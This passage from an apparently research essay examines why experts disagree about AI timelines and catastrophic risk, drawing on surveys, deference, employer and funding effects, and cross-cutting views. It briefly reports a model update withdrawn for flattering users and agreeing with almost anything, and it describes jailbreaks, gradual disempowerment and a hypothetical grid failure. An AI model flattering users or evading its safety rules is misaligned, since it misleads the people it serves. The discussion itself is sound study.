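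The votes are weak evidence of social influence, because people may vote for a memo that persuaded them or for one they already agreed with. Knowing when people answered would help more. However, if 30 people had answered before the memos and 29 after, the share wanting more resources would have to differ by about 23 percentage points to stand out from chance. A stronger design would poll guests when they accept the invitation, give the memos to a random half of them before a second poll, and ask the same questions of comparable people who weren't invited.

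The reading list is a bigger problem for some results than for others. A memo that shifted everyone's views by the same amount would inflate the agreement about priorities but leave the correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and risk unchanged. The choice of whom to invite could distort both results.

### Deference and information cascades

An information cascade happens when people adopt an opinion because others hold it, and later arrivals count every adopter as fresh evidence. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raises this worry about AGI forecasts, which might all come from the same ten or so people. A commenter gave an example from 2018, when more than a dozen acquaintances said AI would soon reach a certain milestone because smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from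 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the acquaintances' opinions together were little more evidence than his alone.

*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two forums named the three people they deferred to most. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves, meaning that they relied on their own judgment. Each was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky came next.

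These answers are some evidence against a simple cascade from one leader, but they probably understate deference. Anyone could respond, and people with independent views may have been more eager to do so. A commenter noted that claiming your own view carries prestige, so the survey may record whom people claim to defer to rather than whom they actually defer to. People also find it hard to tell whether their own views are independent. Another commenter, on the earlier essay, described people who think they are weighing technical reasons when they are mostly using them as an excuse to trust the person giving them.

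*The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025) contains a similar admission. In 2016 its author explained his research on decision theory with a long argument about AI design, and he now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. He thinks the present consensus that AGI will arrive within a decade is somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seems. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people planning to spend their careers on AI safety could have worked out the main strategic questions themselves, and said he had criticized several of Yudkowsky's choices at the time. So dissent was available, but the author and many others apparently gave it less weight.

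*Broad Timelines* explains in a footnote that its writer usually states probabilities close to their personal view "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account would make the writer's median date for AGI slightly later and the range wider, so at least in this case, deference doesn't shorten timelines.

### Academics and skeptics

Academics have also faced social pressure over their views on AI risk. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. A young academic who took the risks seriously had good reason to keep quiet. Saphra now describes safety as a very hot topic, and applications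 to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. This evidence consists of recollections and application counts, and nobody seems to have tracked individual academics' opinions over this period. AI also became much more capable in those years, so some academics may have been responding to evidence rather than social pressure.

The safety community screens newcomers. To join the Alignment Forum, an online venue for technical work, people must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. An independent researcher told Transformer that hiring people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers. If people mostly know others who agree with them, both practices will admit more people with the same views, even if neither is meant to exclude dissenters.

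Mistrusting someone can also lead people to move away from that person's view, rather than just ignore it. A commenter on the essay about reporting timelines suggested, without data, that safety researchers might show this "anti-deference" when they hear the skeptic Gary Marcus argue that current methods can't lead to AGI, and become *more* confident that it is near. Trust never falls below zero in Weatherall and O'Connor's rule, so anti-deference would separate camps faster than their model allows.

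The best evidence that both camps respond to their peers comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would change participants' minds. For both the concerned and the skeptical, one highly informative question was whether their peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, but the researchers thought it more likely that participants reasoned that if people they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, something surprising must have happened. That is reasonable for one person, but when everyone in a group does it, a single change of mind can be counted as evidence many times.

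### Following the same people

A talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 allows a comparison between self-selection and persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports P(doom) estimates from 89 audience members who answered both before and after the event. Their average beforehand was 50.5%, 34 points above that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The event, which included counterarguments from a moderator, raised the average by 6 points. Self-selection therefore seems to matter much more than an hour of persuasion, though some of the 34-point gap comes from asking the audience to assume that nobody impedes AI companies.

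Average scores rose by 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher score afterward and two gave a lower one. If newcomers change their views most, researchers who start studying people after they have joined a community will find stable opinions and wrongly conclude that members arrived with them. But if exposure had lasting effects, people who already knew the arguments well should have arrived more worried than the others, and they were not significantly more worried. That difference would be hard to detect in this audience, though, because everyone had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study also had no comparison group or later follow-up, and some people may have wanted to please the speaker.

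Surveys of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety or fund it, provide a longer record. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, matched the responses of 184 people who answered in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level, an imbalance that chance would almost never produce. The imbalance was smaller when they had to name a single top cause, with 24 switching to AI and 13 switching away from it.

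So members did change their minds, and new members were not the only reason the community grew more concerned about AI. The cause of these changes is less clear, because there was no comparison group outside the movement and outsiders also saw news about AI, such as a computer's defeat of one of the world's best Go players in 2016. People who left the movement are also missing from the data. If 29 people had lowered AI's priority and then stopped answering, they would cancel out the net gain.

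Hurford and Barnett also found that people who had joined by 2013 favored AI as a cause more than later recruits did, and they suggest that exposure to the movement increases support. This comparison is weaker evidence, because each year's recruits may start out with different views. On global poverty, for instance, newcomers were less supportive than veterans in the 2015 survey but more supportive in 2017. Support for work on AI risk has since kept rising, according to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, but we can't tell from the average whether individual members changed their views or the mix of members changed.

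LEAP repeatedly asked a broader set of people to forecast AI's impact. Over nine months, 74% of them stayed within one level of their first forecast. Of the rest, about 40 people raised their forecasts and 29 lowered them, a difference small enough to be chance, although the averages did go up. This stability suggests that nothing, including friends and new models, was rapidly changing the panelists' views. It doesn't show how they formed those views, since many had presumably held them for years.

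The experts' average was also 0.36 levels above the superforecasters' at first, but the gap narrowed to 0.17 after nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' most common best guess went from a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to a "technology of the century", like electricity. The superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, whose earlier forecasts were public by then, or both groups may have responded to the same progress. The public's forecasts barely changed, which fits either explanation.

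Individual changes are easy to misread as conformity. If the answers have a reliability of 0.6, a panelist who starts one level above the group's average will on average land about 0.4 levels closer to it the next time, even if nobody has influenced anybody. But noise moves other people's answers away from the average, so the group's spread stays the same, whereas real conformity would shrink it. A test for conformity should therefore compare the spread of answers among people who talk to one another with the spread among people who don't.

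LEAP could collect this data. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project, and LEAP's ninth wave has already asked about catastrophic risk. If LEAP repeated that question and asked panelists whose opinions they follow, researchers could check whether panelists' views move toward those of the people they follow more than toward those of equally informed strangers. They would also have to keep surveying panelists who change fields or lose interest in AI, because otherwise the data would again leave out people who disagreed and left.

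## Comparing views by employer, discipline and funding source

Employers surround people with like-minded colleagues and also pay them. Critics of every camp suspect that the money decides the opinion, since people paid by an AI company have a reason to think AI is safe and people paid by a safety nonprofit have a reason to think it isn't. This suspicion matters only if views differ between employers, and the two most relevant surveys seem to give conflicting results on that.

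### Professions in Field's survey and in LEAP

Field reports average agreement with each statement by profession, on the survey's five-point scale.

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always switch off an AI that misbehaves | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
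| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Only 9.3% of the sample were safety researchers, probably eight people. The percentages for the four professions match counts of 57, 14, 8 and 7 out of 86, so about 25 of the 111 respondents seem not to have given a profession. With so few safety researchers, the true gap between them and academics on the first statement could be between about 0.8 and 2.6 points. The gap is still too large to be due to chance, but the 0.3-point gap between academics and industry could easily be.

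On average across the survey's nine statements, safety researchers differed from academics by about one point, and people in industry differed from them by about a quarter of a point. Industry respondents were also the firmest in rejecting the idea that safety work wastes time. With 14 people, that is weak evidence, but their employers' interest in moving fast would suggest the opposite.

Murphy and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in LEAP among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, using 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant more AI progress. They compared all six pairs of groups on each forecast, which gave 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because many of the forecasts are for different years or percentiles of the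 same question, so a single real difference can appear several times. Murphy and colleagues concluded that their data don't support the popular belief that economists are the skeptics and AI company staff the optimists.

Comparisons between such small groups can miss real differences. Comparing two groups of 76 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.45 standard deviations. But Field's safety researchers and academics differ by about 1.4 standard deviations on whether risks are overstated, and LEAP would almost certainly have detected a gap that size between its professions.

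### Why both results can hold

LEAP has no separate category for safety researchers, who could belong to any of its groups. Suppose they made up 20% of the policy group and 5% of the economists, and were 1.4 SDs more worried than everyone else. The two groups' averages would then differ by only 0.15 × 1.4, or about 0.2 SDs, which LEAP would usually miss.

In Field's data, profession accounts for about 19% of the variation in answers about overstated risks, but about 1% when safety researchers are excluded. Where the two surveys overlap, both show that views differ very little between people at universities and people at companies, but a good deal between people who work on AI safety and those who don't.

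The two surveys also asked about different things. LEAP's 68 forecasts cover topics such as scores on a mathematics test, driverless taxis and electricity use, but not catastrophe. A safety researcher and an economist can both expect AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and disagree completely about whether it will kill anyone. Field asked about attitudes, and respondents could interpret "overstated" differently. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might agree that people overstate it if they are thinking of Yudkowsky, but disagree if they are thinking of LeCun.

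LEAP's ninth wave asked about catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only a single median for all the experts. Splitting those answers by profession, with safety researchers as a separate group, would settle much of the question.

Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI experts (a group that combines company staff with policy researchers) differed slightly in their general forecasts and more about what powerful AI would do. Both groups expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year up to 2030. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, the median AI expert expected 5.3% growth in the late 2040s and the median economist expected 3.5%. That difference is large in economic terms, but the typical economist's range ran from 1% to 7%, so most economists would not find the AI experts' figure absurd.

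### Affiliation among people who work on AI risk

Grouping people by profession can hide differences between employers. The 44-reply survey of safety researchers, which Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran in 2021, allows a comparison by employer. The table gives the probabilities respondents assigned to a drastically worse future caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended.

| Affiliation | Average | Median |
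|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given (17 people) | 45% | 35% |
| All 44 | 40% | 30% |

The five people at MIRI raised the overall average from 35% to 40%. The average in a survey of safety researchers can therefore be much higher or lower depending on how many people from one small organization answer. The 17 respondents who named no employer may have included more MIRI staff, or worried people at companies who didn't want to be identified. Bensinger also warned that some respondents knew his views and might have leaned toward them.

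In 2017, he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of a similar outcome above 10%. In his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organizations (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but people also easily overestimate how common a view is when most of their colleagues hold it.

These results are old, and newer surveys rarely allow the same comparison, partly because surveys of AI researchers mostly reach academics. Of the AI researchers surveyed in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 78% were in academia and 17.5% in industry. In the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia. If company staff hold different views, these samples would partly hide the difference. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers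 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to the newest survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which suggests that worry is now common among researchers in general.

Comparisons between countries are even rarer. In the 2025 sample, 49% of the researchers came from Asia but only 18% lived there, so a comparison by country could give different results depending on whether it used origin or residence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared company leaders and found that since 2024 the heads of American AI laboratories have been publishing essays about what could go wrong, while their Chinese counterparts have not. That is little evidence of what Chinese researchers believe, and the AI Impacts survey gave no sign that researchers educated in Asia worry less.

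### Company leaders' timelines

AI company leaders have given some of the earliest dates for AGI. Murphy and colleagues collected the leaders' statements shown in the table. The other rows come from surveys, and the definitions vary.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
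| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, probably, before January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |
| National security practitioners | 2026 | AGI by 2032 (median best guess) |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI by 2033 (median) |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 (median) |

The LEAP experts are more doubtful than their date of 2050 suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together, these estimates imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, a date later than any the leaders gave. Machine-learning researchers were even more doubtful in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%, according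 to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

Early dates help companies attract investors and staff, so financial incentives are a plausible explanation here. But company leaders have similar incentives, yet their dates differ by up to ten years, and people who don't sell AI also give early dates. The figure for national security practitioners comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill ten million people or more by 2050. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that nearly half had experience in the Defense Department. However, they were not typical officials, because 93% had already worked on AI policy or strategy in some form.

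It is unclear whether ordinary employees share their leaders' timelines. LEAP's industry experts seem no more optimistic than its other experts, but only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The rest worked at other companies, where people may have less reason, or less evidence, to expect AGI soon.

### Who pays for the research

The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It also paid for the study by Karger and colleagues and funded LEAP with the donor Craig Falls. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge program, supplied most of the safety researchers in Field's survey and also paid for the survey. Much of the evidence about whether safety researchers are too worried therefore comes from studies funded by organizations that fund or train those researchers.

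Not all of the results suit the funders. LEAP's experts expect much slower progress than company leaders do, which weakens the case for urgency, and Narayanan, the most prominent defender of the normal-technology view, is a coauthor of the paper. Field's suggestion that skeptics are unfamiliar with safety research is more convenient for a program that teaches it. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the survey, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are wrong.

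Industry researchers' main conflict of interest is obvious, since AI companies pay them, often partly in shares. Critics' interests are harder to trace. The LEAP paper lists Narayanan's employer as Princeton University, which doesn't show who funds his research. Professors' salaries seldom depend on their views on AI, but their reputations can. Yudkowsky and Soares, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Bender and Hanna have all published books defending their positions, and any of them would lose some standing by publicly changing their mind.

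### Money against two rival explanations

Even a large gap in views between people with different employers wouldn't prove that money caused it. People may choose employers that already share their views, or insiders may know more. These three explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Money shapes belief | People choose like-minded employers | Insiders know more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes jobs | Views move toward the new employer's interests | Views had already changed before the move | Views change as the person learns, whatever the employer wants |
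| Outsiders see the same evidence | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| Forecasts come due | Insiders' errors favor their employer | Insiders do no better | Insiders do better |
| Accurate forecasts earn more | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains |

Some staff at AI companies clearly don't play down the danger, although we would expect them to if money shaped belief. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers commonly put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

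If a company's interests can explain both low and high estimates of AI risk, they don't explain either. Yet people often attribute talk of extinction to marketing, because it makes the product sound powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If he is right, commercial pressure affects what people say more than what they believe. This is one person's account, though, and employees who are calm about the risk rarely make the news.

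Coxon's resignation is also an example of people choosing employers by their views, since it left Anthropic with one fewer very worried researcher. His work would have given him a lot of inside knowledge about how fast AI is improving but much less about whether governments will respond, and P(doom) depends on both.

**Safety nonprofits.** A safety nonprofit needs donors to believe that the risk is serious, so its staff have a financial reason to be pessimistic. But this incentive can't easily explain why, in Bensinger's survey, MIRI's average estimate of the chance of disaster was 80% and everyone else's was much lower. Nearly everyone he surveyed had a job that depended on the risk being worth studying, and a 10% chance justifies such a job about as well as an 80% chance does. It seems more likely that very pessimistic people joined MIRI, or that people became more pessimistic there because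 of the arguments and colleagues they encountered.

University researchers don't depend on AI companies for their salaries, yet their answers in Field's survey were close to those of people in industry. This is fairly good evidence that salaries don't explain industry's skepticism, but it isn't conclusive, because companies also fund university research and hire university graduates.

The claim that insiders know more is hard to apply here because each group knows things the other doesn't. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while safety researchers knew less than others about some standard machine-learning concepts. These results give some support to a safety researcher who said that academics haven't studied the danger, and to an academic who said that safety researchers don't know how the systems work. They don't show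 whose estimate of the risk is better.

LEAP already pays panelists partly for accuracy, which should discourage them from giving the answer their employer would like. This may be one reason forecasts differ so little between its professions, but the incentive is weak for a forecast about 2100, since no one will collect the payment. To test whether money explains the gaps between employers, researchers could offer accuracy payments to a random half of the panelists and see whether the gaps shrink.

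The other test is to follow people who change jobs. LEAP records panelists' employers when they join the panel, and it already repeats some questions. If changing employers typically shifted people's answers by half as much as they otherwise vary between surveys, about 31 job changers would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Their answers over the year before the move would show whether their views had changed first.

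## Finding people whose views cut across the packages

Some people accept one belief from a package and reject the rest. If even one coherent person expects AGI soon and thinks the risk is low, then short timelines don't logically force anyone to expect a catastrophe. But such people exist even when two beliefs are closely linked. If answers follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, the share of people who are above average on one question and below average on the other is

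share = ½ − arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. The share is a third when *r* is 0.5, and still about a fifth when *r* is 0.8. A list of exceptions therefore can't show that a link is weak. Exceptions are more useful for their reasons, which show what else a person has to believe before one answer leads to another.

### Fast progress with low risk

Accelerationists combine short timelines with optimism, but they make awkward examples because Altman has also signed a warning about extinction. A blogger at The Deep Dish worried about AI doom for years after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016. By 2025 the blogger saw an "explosion in AI capabilities" but had become much less worried.

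One reason is that the writer separates intelligence from agency. Living things act to keep their temperature and chemistry within safe limits. A language model has no such limits to maintain, so the writer doesn't expect it to develop its own goals. The writer also rejects the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and argues that a mind that can create new explanations will also work out better moral ones. The writer admits that people can create new explanations and still run factory farms.

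Neither argument depends on how fast AI improves, so the combination is coherent. The writer also denies that AGI is near, so this is a case of fast progress with low risk, not of short timelines with low risk. But the argument about agency may not provide much safety. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) offers a comparison with the chess program Stockfish, which doesn't want to win but reliably chooses moves that lead to winning.

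Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, comes closer on timelines. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he expects economic growth to pass 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while his former colleague Ege Erdil expects that to take about 35 years. Barnett thinks most of AI's value will come from ordinary work across the economy rather than from a few brilliant artificial scientists. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, both men question the idea that the future must be either utopia or extinction. They share this doubt despite their very different timelines, though it isn't the same as having a low P(doom).

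### Late or gradual AI with serious risk

It is harder to find prominent people who expect AGI late and think the risk is high, partly because surveys usually cover only the risk before 2100. The best group example is the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who expected AI to transform the world slowly but still saw a serious danger over the next thousand years. Carlini argues that distant dangers matter because in 20 years' time "it will be 20 years from now".

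Christiano is the nearest individual example. His timelines were fairly long when he debated Yudkowsky, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his P(doom) as about 50%. He is a clearer example of someone who expects a gradual takeoff and still sees serious risk. Even his "slow" takeoff would leave governments little time. He has also long argued that people could gradually lose control as they hand more decisions to AI systems that are good at hitting measurable targets but not at achieving what people want.

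The "gradual disempowerment" argument doesn't assume that AI systems disobey. Governments look after people partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI did all that work, most people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Carlini (2025) describes a version of this in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*. An autocrat today has to keep perhaps 10% to 20% of the population happy, but AI that enforced laws and ran the administration could reduce that to a tiny group. One of Field's respondents had a similar worry, and said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than slow, accumulating harms to society.

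People can expect a gradual takeoff and still be very worried if they doubt that institutions will respond in time. Carlini takes seriously the possibility that even gradual change won't give people enough time to notice the problem and vote against it, because courts and legislatures may still be debating early harms when much more capable systems arrive.

### Tractable alignment with strong regulation

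Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, considers alignment solvable but wants the American government to take charge of developing AGI. He fears that companies would make mistakes in a rapid takeoff and that rival countries would steal their work. His proposal is state control more than regulation in the usual sense, but it separates two beliefs that people often treat as one: that the technical problem is hard, and that companies shouldn't be left to handle it.

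Even if takeoff is slow, there is another reason for strong rules: an AI that does what its user wants is dangerous when the user wants to hurt people. Carlini points out that even if developers fixed every "jailbreak" (a trick that makes a model ignore its safety rules), a model still couldn't tell whether someone asking about a flaw in a program wants to repair it or exploit it. In his later essay, he compares this with uranium, which is only a material, but nobody is allowed to enrich it in a garage. He suggests deciding in advance what would change one's mind. For example, someone could support the open release of models only while they can't easily help a person make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon.

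Whether easy alignment weakens the case for regulation depends partly on what "alignment" means. If it means obedience to the user, successful alignment makes it more important to control who has access to AI. If it means acting in the interests of society as a whole, an aligned AI would refuse to help with an attack, so there would be less need for regulation.

### Present harms and extinction together

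Carlini says researchers should work on all of AI's harms. He spends about half his time on risks he once considered science fiction, though he mostly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. He works at Anthropic and says readers should allow for his financial interest in AI's success. His views have changed a good deal since 2019, when he went to a dinner at OpenAI as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious about GPT-2, an early language model.

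Carlini gives several reasons for rejecting the choice between present and future harms. He wants to recruit people who now work on making models more capable, rather than move safety researchers from one harm to another. At the 2025 language-model conference where he spoke, he counted about 80% of the papers as work on improving the models. Researchers also can't easily switch fields, since an expert on biased hiring software may have little to contribute on alignment. He also thinks that, for now, progress on one kind of harm tends to help with the others. He expects this to change if people propose measures such as government monitoring of every computer chip, which would badly damage privacy and make sense only to someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility.

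Carlini gives these dangers equal attention but considers doom "strictly less likely" than nearer harms, because he thinks any world that ends in doom will go through lesser disasters first. If he is right, anyone who thinks extinction is likely should also expect those lesser disasters, and the two worries should correlate positively. People who treat one as a distraction from the other must disagree about something else. He suggests they often disagree about how capable AI will get, since people who focus on immediate harms tend to expect progress to level off soon.

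At least one prominent skeptic has moved toward Carlini's position. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2024 book that existential risk shouldn't "detract" from immediate harms. Carlini reports that Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets using the word. Kapoor could say so without giving up the rest of the normal-technology view, which suggests that the view never depended on treating existential risk as a distraction.

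### How Lifland and Erdil disagree

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Erdil have very different timelines. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time of an exchange that Epoch AI cites. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years before AI could do all remote work. Epoch AI reports that a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, reveal about progress toward human-level AI. The gap in their timelines is not due to one of them expecting AI to improve much faster on these tests.

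Better test results might not bring their forecasts closer together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both expect AI to get nearly perfect scores on today's benchmarks within two years, but Lifland expects AGI to take another four years after that and Erdil expects it to take another eighteen. If AI gets those scores a year early, both may expect AGI a year sooner, but their dates will still be fourteen years apart.

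This pattern is not typical. Among the 421 people in the forecasting survey that Epoch AI analyzed, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Lifland and Erdil show that a person can hold one of these beliefs without the other.

Erdil argues that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so he prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that AI would earn roughly $20 trillion a year if it did all the world's remote work. Spending on chips from NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI hardware, was about $100 billion in 2024. Starting from that figure, revenue would have to grow 200-fold, or double about 7.6 times. If it doubled every year, that would take just under eight years. But if the first doubling took one year and each later one took 30% longer than the one before, it would take about 22 years. Erdil expects growth to slow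 because it did in earlier booms, such as the internet boom of the 1990s.

He does change his forecasts in response to new evidence. *AI Timelines* gives his November 2023 median for the automation of nearly all remote jobs as 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. He later told Barnett that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected, and that his estimate for AI able to do any remote job had fallen to about 30 years. AI's progress in mathematics had also surprised him, but he considered it much less relevant.

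Lifland's group has since come to share some of Erdil's doubts about benchmarks. Its forecasts used to rely on the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning how long a person would need for the coding tasks they can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which Lifland co-wrote, says it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. The group now gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and also uses revenue. Its timelines became slightly shorter after the change.

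So the disagreement about benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. Lifland's group and Erdil are also forecasting different things. Lifland's group uses revenue to predict when AI will automate coding. That could happen long before AI can do every remote job, unless automated coding quickly leads to everything else. In *AI 2027*, everything else follows in about a year. Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster for even a few months without much more computing power. He thinks researchers would soon run short of real-world data and of computing power for experiments.

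Erdil also departs from the normal-technology package, although his timelines fit it. He expects explosive economic growth once AI has automated much of the economy. His answers would be close to Narayanan and Kapoor's in a survey about dates alone, but closer to Lifland's in one about how much AI will eventually change the world.

### A belief that belongs to neither package

In Field's survey, agreement that some AIs may be "moral patients", whose welfare matters, correlated little with the other beliefs, so the statement belongs to neither the "tool" nor the "agent" viewpoint. Of the experts, 57% agreed with it, 21% disagreed and 22% were neutral.

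Field also says that support was similar across professions, but safety researchers averaged 4.29 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. There were too few safety researchers to measure the gap precisely or to affect the correlations much. Their greater support and their lower ratings on whether people overstate the risks would together produce a correlation of only about −0.10.

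In a sample split evenly between safety researchers and others, the same gaps would produce a correlation of about −0.25 if answers within each group had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Concern for AI welfare could then look like part of the worried package, even if it was unrelated to worry within each group.

### Writing a future from random answers

Heninger's exercise is to write a plausible future that fits random answers to his nine questions. Each answer is set by one binary digit, with 0 for a worried answer and 1 for an unworried one. The first nine binary digits of √2 after the point are 011010100, a more mixed pattern than the corresponding digits of π.

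| Question | Digit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | 0 | Soon |
| Takeoff | 1 | Gradual |
| Whether good values are fragile | 1 | No, similar ethical systems are about as good |
| Teaching an AI values | 0 | Hard |
| Making an AGI accept correction | 1 | Easy |
| Simple failures before catastrophic ones | 0 | No |
| Extinction if nobody solves alignment | 1 | Unlikely |
| Designing good rules | 0 | Hard |
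| Enforcing them | 0 | Hard |

Here is one future that fits. A company builds AGI in 2029, but further progress needs new chips and long experiments, so AI doesn't far exceed human ability until the 2040s. Nobody manages to teach the systems a chosen set of values. The systems pick up a rough mixture from their training, which is good enough for most purposes, and they accept correction. Operators fix odd decisions on the spot, so the public never hears about them. Legislators have no incidents to learn from and base their rules on tests that are soon out of date, and many countries ignore the rules. During a heat wave in 2036, thousands of copies of one system are managing power grids. They all make the same bad trade-off and cut electricity to hospitals and water pumps. Hundreds of thousands of people die before operators order the copies to stop. The copies obey at once, and humanity is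 never close to extinction.

The claim that a gradual takeoff would produce no simple failures first is the hardest part to believe. It could hold only if "simple failures" means failures the public notices, and even then it is doubtful. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its models, because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. A gradual takeoff would leave years for more failures like that to happen.

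Early AGI, a fast takeoff and rules that governments can easily enforce are also hard to combine. Lifland describes a version of this problem in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says he and his co-writers tried to write a good ending for *AI 2027* in which solving alignment required a long slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics believable. In the ending they published, a slowdown of a few months is enough, and he accepts that the characters couldn't be very confident of success.

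That is some evidence that those answers fit together badly, but it also depends on who is writing, since people who already doubt that governments can cooperate will find a story about cooperation implausible. The same group has since proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, although a group can propose a policy without expecting governments to adopt it.

Other combinations of beliefs are consistent even though they look contradictory. For example, an AI could have bad values and resist correction without being likely to cause extinction, if people never gave it much power. Narayanan and Kapoor propose controls meant to produce that result.

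If only the two resistant combinations are impossible, they rule out 128 and 64 of the 512 patterns, with no overlap. That leaves 320, far more than the all-worried and all-unworried patterns that Heninger noticed people favoring. Still, ruling out one combination of answers to two questions can make those answers strongly correlated. If gradual takeoff never goes with an absence of simple failures, and the other three combinations are equally common, worried answers to those two questions will correlate at 0.5. That correlation would be entirely warranted, but it wouldn't explain why people who are worried about takeoff also think rules are hard to design.

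These counts depend on one set of judgments about what is believable, and a believable future can still be very unlikely. A better version would give the same random patterns to writers from several camps, then have people from other camps rate the stories without knowing who wrote them. Patterns that everyone found implausible would probably reflect real links between the questions, while patterns that only one camp rejected would be better evidence of that camp's assumptions than of such links.

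## Checking the camps against forecasts that have resolved

Readers can usually agree on whether a forecast came true, even if they disagree about whether an imagined future is believable. If one camp understands AI better than the others, its forecasts should have been more accurate. But most of the forecasts that have resolved are about how fast AI improves, and people who disagree about catastrophe often agree about that.

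### The 2022 tournament

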